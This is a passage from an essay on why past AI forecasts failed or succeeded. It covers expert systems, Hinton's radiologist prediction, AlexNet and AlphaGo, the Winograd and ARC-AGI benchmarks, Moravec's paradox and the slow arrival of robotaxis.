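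Many researchers were already worried. Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, told *Fortune* in 1984 that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. That year Drew McDermott asked a conference panel that included R1's author to imagine that in five years autonomous vehicles had failed to work, every start-up had gone bankrupt and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. He wanted researchers to prevent this by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

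Much of it happened roughly on his schedule. Many companies had been running their AI programs on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for the field's main programming language. Around 1987 ordinary workstations became fast enough to replace them, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The American military cut its AI spending, and many of the start-ups closed or changed business. Mitchell recalls that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was told to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. The Fifth Generation project reached its planned end in 1992, having cost more than $400 million according to the *New York Times*. Its experimental machines roughly reached the lower end of the speed target, but they could not converse or translate as planned, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, complained that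 outsiders had exaggerated its aims.

Some of the collapse had little to do with hype or the limits of AI, since Lisp machine makers lost their customers to cheaper computers. The failure of expert systems is more informative. In *AI: Great Expectations*, a trade magazine column, Brooks (1988) blamed representations that were too simple. The systems failed as soon as a case fell outside their rules, and broadening the rules had proved "frustratingly difficult". Mitchell adds that the specialists who supplied the rules relied on common-sense knowledge they never thought to mention. Even R1 needed constant updating. By the end of the decade it had more than 10,000 rules, and Digital's engineers expected about 40 per cent of such a system's rules to change every year as the products changed.

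Technical limits therefore better explain why the promised systems never arrived, since the rules would have been just as brittle if the promises had been more modest. Hype better explains the size of the crash. R1 went on saving money, and a field that had promised only more programs like it would have had much less funding to lose. But the hype was harmful only because the technology fell short of it, and people would now remember the promoters of 1983 as far-sighted if Digital's success had been easy to repeat in medicine and law.

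### Radiologists

Digital could put R1 to work quickly because it owned the factory, the catalogue and the orders. There are usually more obstacles between capability (what a system can do in a test) and deployment (its reliable use at scale). Hinton did not account for these obstacles in one of the best-known failed forecasts of the 2010s. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

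The ten years are nearly over, and there are more radiologists. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 of them, 55 per cent more than in 2016, and used more than 250 AI models. According to the journalist Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologist vacancies were also at a record high. In a European survey in 2024, 48 per cent of the radiologists who replied said they used AI, compared with 20 per cent in 2018.

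Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most medical images within a few years.

Even his narrower claim has only partly come true. In September 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases. Specialists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, trainees 45 per cent and the best model 30 per cent. Two months later a newer model scored 51 per cent, so such results soon go out of date. Programs built for a single kind of image do much better. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a program scored each breast X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most X-rays then went to one radiologist instead of the usual two, which cut the number of readings by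 44 per cent. Final results published in January 2026 showed slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings than with two radiologists and no AI.

Such savings would not necessarily put radiologists out of work. Mousa cites a study in which they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the time they spent on interpretation, the total work per scan would fall by 18 per cent. Radiologists could then handle about 22 per cent more scans, and hospitals with long waiting lists would send them. Hospitals also need someone to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton had generalised from one task to a whole occupation. He did not sell radiology software, so financial incentives explain little of his mistake.

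Sceptics can use the same distinction to make safer forecasts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that the world was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists with AI programs. Both claims could remain true even if AI wrote most of the world's code.

### How fast technology spreads

In August 2026, Brooks argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that outrageously wrong forecasts often come from confusing processes that run at very different speeds. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration. After that, improvements may arrive about every six months. Hype can grow from nothing to bus advertisements in about a year. A well-engineered product typically takes twenty years or more to reach mass adoption, even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the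 world's economy takes over fifty years of deployment at scale.

His main example for software is the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began developing it in 1969, and commercial versions were on sale fifteen years later. Linux, a free system of the same kind, followed in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Linux now runs on most of the computers behind internet services and on billions of phones. Copies of software cost almost nothing, but businesses still have to change how they work, and many prefer to wait to see how others get on.

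A reader objected in the comments that these cycles are getting shorter, and that what took the car fifty years might take generative AI ten. Brooks replied that people in all his other examples had also thought their own time was different. He gave no figures, and some evidence supports the reader. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, counting from the first mass-market product of each.

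People could start using generative AI immediately because they already owned the phones and computers it runs on. However, Bick and his colleagues found that it had spread at work only about as fast as the personal computer. The reader is therefore probably right about how quickly people try new software, but Brooks may still be right about how slowly firms reorganise around it. His examples cannot settle the matter because he chose slow ones, and four years of experience with chatbots is too little to test a claim about fifty years.

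### Optimists who were right

McDermott ended his attack on AI researchers by saying he had faith that people in other fields would turn out to have "equally bad faults". If he was right, those faults cannot explain why AI forecasts failed when other bold forecasts succeeded. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who worked for a chip manufacturer, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until 1975. He was roughly right, even though he extrapolated from a handful of early data points and had an incentive to promote his industry.

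Critics of forecasts also make mistakes. In his 1988 column, Brooks mocked a Stanford professor for predicting in 1962 that neural networks would make programming obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to them in English. In 2025 he traced the claim to a paper by Bernard Widrow, who had written only that people would teach his machine "with the language of men", and admitted that he had overstated the prediction. Widrow was planning a machine with about 1,500 adjustable connections. People do now ask neural networks for programs in plain English, but this came some sixty years later and with networks that have more than a billion times as many connections as Brooks thinks Widrow's machine would have had.

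Hinton's record is the clearest case, because he made both a good forecast and a bad one within a few years. His remark about documents, which Mitchell cites as a fallacy, has held up well. Networks grew to hundreds of billions of connections and, by outside estimates, to trillions, and they now summarise and discuss long documents about as well as many people. His forecast about radiologists failed, although he had the same faith in neural networks when he made it and the same reasons to promote them. A program that reads documents needs little besides text and computers, but a hospital that wants to replace its radiologists also has to find someone to talk to the patients and answer for the mistakes.

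## Wrong formalism or underestimated complexity: what learned systems show

Hinton was right about documents because neural networks improved far more than most researchers expected. Their success is the best evidence on whether the early programs failed because they used the wrong formalism or because they were copying something too complex. In January 2001, Brooks listed four possible reasons why artificial systems still seemed so much less capable than living ones. His list is unusually useful because he wrote it more than a decade before the breakthrough and so could not fit it to the outcome.

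### Brooks's four explanations

Brooks first considered whether researchers had everything right except a few parameters, so that neural networks might work better with five layers of artificial neurons than with the usual three. He thought this unlikely, because somebody would already have stumbled on a combination that worked much better, and rapid progress would have followed. He also considered whether existing models were below some threshold of complexity, so that researchers had all the ideas they needed but had not yet put enough of them together. He thought this might be true, but doubted that it could be true of so many different aspects of biology at once.

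Brooks illustrated his third explanation, a lack of computing power, with the recent example of Deep Blue. After losing to it, Kasparov spoke of its "ability to play as though it had a plan". Yet the program had no strategic planning and differed from its predecessors mainly in speed. Brooks thought the same might happen with models of intelligence.

The last possibility was that everyone was missing something fundamental. Brooks imagined a physics simulation that left out mass. Falling objects would behave correctly at first, and the mistake would show only when they collided. He gave no probabilities, but he devoted the largest part of the essay to this explanation. In *Beyond Computation* (2002), he called it his working hypothesis and compared his colleagues to astronomers before calculus, who could describe the planets' motion with geometry but could not predict it well.

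In the essay he suggested that a missing mathematical principle might explain why vision programs were so poor at recognising objects, separating them from the background and understanding facial expressions. He also predicted that even a computer with as much processing power as the human brain would not play a good game of Go "using brute-force search alone".

### AlexNet and AlphaGo

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in a contest to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million trained connections in eight layers and learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. When its designers removed any one of the middle layers, accuracy fell by about two percentage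 points.

Brooks's remark about five layers was therefore much closer to the truth than he thought. Researchers had mostly used few layers because deep networks were hard to train. Training works backwards from the error in the final answer, and at each layer it multiplies the correction by the slope of the units' response curve. The S-shaped curve then popular has a slope of at most 1/4, so after five layers the correction could shrink to (1/4)⁵, or about a thousandth, unless large connection strengths made up for it. AlexNet avoided this shrinkage with the kind of small adjustment Brooks had in mind, using units with a slope of 1 for any positive input.

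But nobody could have found the combination by chance in 2001. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A desktop computer of that year could reasonably do a billion a second, so the training would have taken about sixteen years. Krizhevsky did it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The training images were not available in 2001 either, since ImageNet dates from 2009. Brooks's first three explanations were each partly right, and fixing only one of the three problems would have achieved little.

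His fourth explanation, that we are missing some principle, holds up less well, at least for vision. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, traces the basic artificial neuron to work done between 1943 and 1960, and the design that recognises a shape anywhere in a picture to 1979. The modern training method existed by about 1982, so all three were available when he wrote the essay. He now says that deep learning "unexpectedly crushed" many other approaches to computer vision. He also calls artificial neurons extraordinarily primitive compared with what neuroscientists know about real ones. Our understanding of the brain may still lack some principle, but engineers did not need it to build systems that recognise objects.

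Brooks was right about Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo did search, but two kinds of network guided it. One kind, trained at first on about 30 million positions from games by strong players, gave each legal move a probability *P* of being an expert's choice. Another estimated who would win from a given position. At each step the search tried the move with the highest value of

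*Q* + *c* × *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of the move so far, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a constant. Suppose one move has a *P* of 0.4 and another 0.01. The first move's bonus starts forty times larger and takes 39 tries to shrink to the second's starting bonus. If the first move leads to bad positions, its *Q* falls and the search switches to other moves sooner. This let AlphaGo spend most of its time on a few of the roughly 250 legal moves, and DeepMind reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

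AlphaGo still used heuristic search, the method of the Logic Theorist, but it learned its rules of thumb instead of having them written by people. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, and its network was more than 2,000 rating points weaker without search. So AlphaGo is poor evidence that search was the wrong formalism. Earlier programs were weak because they judged moves and positions badly, and Go players had never managed to put their own judgement into exact rules.

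Language models fit Brooks's second explanation best. They use much the same artificial neurons as AlexNet, but far more of them, trained on far more data. They also needed the transformer, a design from 2017. For each word it processes, a transformer calculates how relevant the other available words are and combines information from them in proportion to their relevance. Brooks had hoped for a modest missing idea, comparable to computation, that would explain living systems. The transformer was perhaps an idea of that modest kind, but it does not explain living systems.

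### The Winograd Schema Challenge

A program can produce good answers without understanding anything, and some researchers designed tests they thought would expose this. One test was based on a sentence in the thesis of Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". Choosing correctly both times seemed to require knowing how councils and demonstrators behave.

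In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. The two sentences must differ in only a word or two, and both must sound natural. Simple facts about word meanings must not give away the answer, which excludes "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. Word association must not give it away either, which excludes a sentence about a racing car that passes a school bus because it was going so "fast", since that word is associated with racing cars. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A trick such as always choosing the nearest noun works for one sentence in a pair and fails for the other, so it scores 50 per cent on average, while people score about 95 per cent.

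Six programs entered the only contest, in 2016, which used 60 similar pronoun problems taken mostly from books. The best scored 58 per cent. Most of the others relied on knowledge that their programmers had written by hand to cover only the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences by further training a language model on pronoun problems. By November another team had reached 90.1 per cent, and neither team had given its model a rule about permits.

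Some people had expected this. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the challenge's sentences, that engineers would find clever tricks for it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it, as Kocijan later did while he was a graduate student.

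Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and the critic Gary Marcus, conclude that the test was easy to mark but did not measure common sense. They think they were wrong to assume that a machine must work out what a pronoun refers to in the way people do. They also cite flaws in the test, including 37 of the 273 sentences that could be solved by word association. If a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, "repaired" is more closely associated with "roof" than with "tree". But a program that got those 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average only 57 per cent, so this flaw explains little of the 90 per cent score. A more serious problem is that scores dropped significantly when Yanai Elazar and others marked the answers more strictly and changed the training.

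Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test would be to have programs read a long document and answer free-form questions about it, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both every day, though with mistakes. Anyone who accepted that proposal in 2022 should now give them more credit for common sense than their success at resolving pronouns alone justified.

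### The ARC-AGI series

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that was meant to be impossible to prepare for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original private puzzles.

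Making language models larger did little to raise the scores. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024. A contest winner in 2020 solved about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the later gains to methods that let a system adapt to the puzzle in front of it. Contestants in 2024 reached 53.5 per cent by training a network further on each new puzzle's examples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with 172 times as much computing. The new method was essential, but it also gave researchers a new way to benefit from more computing.

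Very small networks provide better evidence that methods matter. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million connections, tens of thousands of times fewer than a large language model. It starts with a guess and improves it up to sixteen times. It solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Another network, CompressARC, has only 76,000 connections and no training before it sees a puzzle. It solved 20 per cent, taking about twenty minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. But the Tiny Recursive Model solved only 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025.

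The large models may also have been trained on ARC material. Chollet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as plain numbers and did not mention colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. They infer that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they cannot tell how much this helped.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score for each level compares the *a* actions that the system used with a human baseline of *h*:

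*S* = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. The Foundation says people can solve all the games, but a game qualified if two of its ten testers completed it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates the average tester's score on the public games at 48 per cent.

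The most recent contest results come from a news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back.

| Date | Test | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private set | NVARC | Contest, $0.20 a puzzle | 24.0% |
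| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private set | Fields Model | Contest, can run offline | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | Claude Opus 4.6 | General prompt, no tools | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, public set | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, public set | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's harness | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
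| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, contest | Tufa Labs | Offline, one graphics processor, nine hours | 72.56% |

The two harnesses for Astra differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning setting at "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

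But the harness cannot explain the whole improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games when OpenAI gave it the same kind of memory. In the standard test on the semi-private games, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent. Most of the progress between July and September therefore came from the new model.

It is harder to establish whether the model improved through scale or new methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which covers both. OpenAI could also have trained the model on similar games. The contest gives clearer evidence that methods matter, because Tufa Labs beat Astra's Standard score with a single graphics processor and no internet connection. The two results are not strictly comparable, since Tufa Labs built its system for this test and contestants can use networks trained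 on larger machines.

Knowledge that people write into a harness can help in one game but not in another. In an early trial, a hand-crafted harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The Foundation concludes that the models could read the grids well enough, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), about a system built for the contest, argues that perception limits the scores more than planning does. Both could be true, since the contest systems have far less computing power than the commercial models.

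With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines, but this forecast failed within six months. Astra's best run still cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

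### Facts in Cyc and connections in a language model

Cyc and language models were both meant to hold a great deal of everyday knowledge, so their sizes give a rough idea of what writing it all down would have involved. Cyc contains about 30 million statements. Brooks puts the adjustable weights of a large language model in the hundreds of billions. Taking 300 billion, the model has

300,000,000,000 / 30,000,000 = 10,000

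times as many numbers as Cyc has statements. Cyc's staff entered an average of 15,000 statements per person-year, so at that pace 300 billion entries would take 20 million person-years.

This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because a statement contains more information than a single connection. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small language models on invented biographies and estimated that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per connection. At that rate, the large model could store 600 billion bits. If a typical Cyc statement combines five terms from a vocabulary of a million, each term takes about 20 bits to specify, so a statement holds about 100 bits and Cyc holds about 3 billion. The ratio then falls from 10,000 to 200, and the work falls to about 400,000 person-years, which is still far beyond any project's means.

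Neither ratio measures how much common sense people need. A language model also stores several languages, computer code and the plots of novels, and it may use many connections to record one fact badly. Cyc can derive new statements from its rules, so it can answer more questions than its list of statements covers. The comparison also does not show whether Cyc would have worked with 200 times as many statements, since its engineers would still have had to keep them from interfering with one another. CompressARC solved a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with 76,000 connections, so some kinds of reasoning may need very little stored knowledge.

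### Learning the complexity

Wrong formalism and underestimated complexity are compatible explanations. Language, vision and common sense may have been as complex as Bar-Hillel and von Neumann feared, and the useful change of formalism may have been to let a machine learn that complexity from examples instead of having people write it down. AlexNet, AlphaGo, the later translation systems and the success of learned systems on the Winograd challenge all fit this account.

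Learning became the better formalism only once there were enough examples and fast enough computers. Rosenblatt had a learned system in 1958, and for decades such systems disappointed people as much as the symbolic ones did, so the view that the machines were too small is also part of the explanation. People also still design much of a learned system by hand, as Brooks argued in his objection to the Bitter Lesson. For example, people designed AlphaGo's search and the layout of the transformer.

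Learned systems also produce their own symbols. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "retract10 to2" meant shortening the mechanism of colour 10 to length 2. When ARC Prize let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added separate programs for combat and moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened. These programs use explicit rules and search, much as Newell and Simon recommended, but a neural network wrote them. Symbolic AI may have struggled less because it used symbols than because people had to supply them all in advance.

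If this account is right, progress should be fastest where a system can learn from many examples and check its own answers. Chollet and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning models can reliably automate a task if their training data cover the subject well and the result can be verified. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. The account would be doubtful if learned systems kept failing at tasks that met both, or if someone matched their performance with hand-written rules.

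### What critics say is still missing

Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks helped make AlexNet possible, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world. In a 2022 interview he said that if you push a table, everyone knows the object on it will move too, but that no text explains this and even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. His claim about what text can teach was wrong, though he could still argue that writing a correct sentence about a table is different from predicting what will happen on a real one.

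Marcus objects that language models reason unreliably. In June 2025 he welcomed a study by researchers at Apple as possibly decisive evidence. The researchers gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves. The models did well on small towers and failed almost completely at around ten discs, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. The AI researcher Alex Lawsen replied that the largest towers needed more moves than the models had room to write down, and that models could solve them by writing a short program. His reply works for fifteen discs, which take 32,767 moves, but ten discs take only 1,023, so the models probably did fail to carry out a simple procedure.

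The next month Marcus argued that models which run programs support his long-held view that AI should combine neural networks with symbols. The solvers Astra wrote itself are good evidence for that view, but weaker evidence for his doubts about scaling up neural networks, because nobody had to add the symbolic part by hand.

In 2025 Mitchell and her colleagues tested whether models succeed for the right reasons by giving several of them simple ARC-style puzzles and asking them to state the rule they had used. When the grids were given as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but more often than people did, they stated rules that relied on superficial features and happened to fit the examples. When the grids were given as pictures, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, although many of their stated rules were still the intended ones. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated their grasp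 of the puzzles with text and underestimated it with pictures. Astra came later, and it would be difficult to use fewer actions than people throughout an unfamiliar game with only superficial rules. But ARC Prize did not test whether Astra succeeded for the right reasons.

A high score can also mislead people who want to use a model for something else. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the perfect score in the table, had taken steps back "on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using a competitor for most of his work. Brooks makes the more basic complaint that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer. When he asked ChatGPT how to adapt a program to a new Apple computer, it gave him plausible names for functions that did not exist. He accepts that specialised coding assistants have since made real progress, but attributes this more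 to the controls that engineers build around the models than to further training.

The best remaining argument for Brooks's missing idea is how much text the models need. Kocijan and colleagues mention models trained on half a trillion words, about 5,000 times the 100 million or so that a child might hear by the age of twelve. LeCun answers that children also learn by seeing. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and taken in about two million bytes a second through the eyes. That is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text used to train the largest models. But children born blind also learn to talk and acquire common sense, so the amount of visual data cannot be the whole answer. Brooks expects researchers to try many replacements for today's artificial neurons and training methods, and predicts that no clear winner will emerge before 2036.

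## Why driving and household work took longer than forecast

Computers could do arithmetic long before they could grasp a cup or climb stairs, roughly the reverse of the order in which children learn these skills. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This is now called Moravec's paradox. If it holds, a program's victory over a chess grandmaster is not evidence that robots will soon be able to do housework.

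### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the large parts of the brain that control these activities contain what their ancestors learned about surviving in the world. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because the older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. In his view, reasoning seems especially difficult only because people are still bad at it.

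Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they could not mark every cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s (Erdil, 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*).

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that such pairs prove little. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the first is trivial and the second seems hopeless. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy and hard for people and machines. A task that is easy for people is then as likely to be easy for machines as hard. But if researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for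 both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, simply because of how they chose the tasks.

A reader of AI as Normal Technology replied that Moravec's paradox was never meant to cover all tasks, only to point out the irony that a simple computer can do things people find hard, such as chess, but cannot do trivial chores. This is a fair defence of Moravec's original remark, but it means the paradox can't be used to forecast progress. Narayanan notes that computer vision used to be a standard example of a hard problem, until neural networks improved abruptly around 2012. The evolutionary argument also predicts the order of progress badly. It implies that machines should master language before vision, because language evolved much later, but they became good at recognising objects about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation.

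Narayanan thinks a better question is whether a task is closed or open. Chess is closed because its rules are complete, whereas legal work and cooking are open because they may involve situations nobody listed in advance. Driving can be either. On an empty motorway a car mostly has to stay in its lane, but in a city a police officer may wave it through a red light.

### From an empty motorway to a mock town

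Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, started with motorway driving. By 1987 his computer-controlled van could drive at 96 kilometres an hour on a stretch without traffic. Computers were then far too slow to analyse whole pictures at that speed, so his program kept a simple model of the road's curve and the van's position, predicted where the lane markings would appear in the next picture, and examined only those small patches. It then corrected the model using the difference between the markings' predicted and actual positions.

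In 1995 a Mercedes automated by Ernst Dickmanns's team drove about 1,700 kilometres in ordinary traffic, from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back. The car drove itself for about 95 per cent of the distance and once went 158 kilometres without help, but a person intervened every nine kilometres on average.

That summer Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan steered mostly by a computer program. The program tried several possible curves for the road, digitally straightened the picture according to each, and followed the curve that made the lane markings and tyre tracks line up best. It steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 per cent, and the two men operated the accelerator and the brake.

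The 98 per cent that the program had done was the easiest part of the job, on mostly easy roads, so more than 2 per cent of the work remained, as in Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy. The distance between failures is a better measure. In the American cities where Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, now operates, human drivers have a crash that injures somebody about once every 265,000 miles. Dickmanns's car needed a person to intervene every 5.6 miles. Not every intervention prevented a crash, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the car clearly had to become thousands of times more reliable.

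In 2000 the US Congress set a goal for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. To encourage the necessary research, the defence research agency DARPA held a race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The best vehicle got stuck after 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a similar 132-mile race, which a Stanford team won. In 2007 six vehicles completed a 60-mile course through a mock town, where they had to obey traffic rules and cope with other cars. The army came nowhere near the 2015 goal, but progress between the races had been remarkably fast.

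Google hired several of the leading competitors and started its own project in 2009. It told the team to complete ten difficult routes in California, each about 100 miles long, without human intervention on any of them. The team did so in less than two years. The public could not hail a driverless car until October 2020, and then only in suburbs of Phoenix.

### The promises of 2015 to 2019

Many executives expected self-driving cars much sooner. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his elder son would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, and that his team was determined to make sure he wouldn't need a licence. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. That same year, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft predicted that most of its rides would be in autonomous cars within five years.

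Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. In April 2019 he told investors that more than a million Tesla robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, would be on the road the following year. He based this figure on the number of cars Tesla would have sold, because he believed they already had the necessary cameras and computers and needed only new software, which Tesla could send to all of them overnight. He could forecast the number of cars quite accurately, but that didn't help him predict when the software would be good enough.

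Brooks has collected twenty such predictions by major executives, mostly from around 2017. Eighteen of them had a deadline of 2025 or earlier. None of these came true by its deadline, and in his judgement none had come true by January 2026 either. The executives worked for competing companies that used different technology, so a flaw in one company's design cannot explain all the failures.

Brooks also observes that the meaning of "self-driving" has changed. In 2017 it usually meant a private car that would take its owner anywhere without help. Today it means a taxi that operates in a limited area and can get help from people remotely. Engineers call a car Level 4 if it needs no human driver within a particular area and range of weather, and Level 5 if it needs none anywhere. No company claims to have reached Level 5. Brooks thinks today's taxis fall somewhat short of Level 4 because they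 depend on remote help.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. At the end of October 2026 it was operating in 15 cities there, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), and it had given 15 million rides in 2025. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six or seven months. Waymo is still tiny compared with Uber, which provided about 13.5 billion trips in 2025. It has also fallen well short of the plan it announced in 2018 to add up to 20,000 Jaguars over the following years, enough for a million trips a day. By December 2025 its whole fleet was about 3,000 cars.

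Growth has become less steady. In California, Waymo gave 3 per cent fewer rides in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, though September was its best month yet. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, links the weak summer to a pause of more than two months in motorway driving. He also calculates from the regulator's figures that 47.9 per cent of the miles Waymo drove that quarter had no passenger aboard. The business is still losing money. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

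Cars needed remote help to resolve 161,824 stops in that quarter, about four for every 100 rides or one every 204 miles. That is much less often than Brooks assumed in January, when he wrote that cars were believed to need help every few miles. But the regulator's figure counts stops, so it may leave out advice to moving cars.

Brooks describes a case in which human help was probably necessary. In November 2025 a delivery lorry was parked on the steep street outside his San Francisco house, with a nine-foot load sticking out at the back. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed away, but it tried twice more. After a long wait it turned partway round, paused, and drove off up the hill. He infers that somebody had told it where to go. A human driver would have seen that the lorry was not going to move for a while and turned round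 at once.

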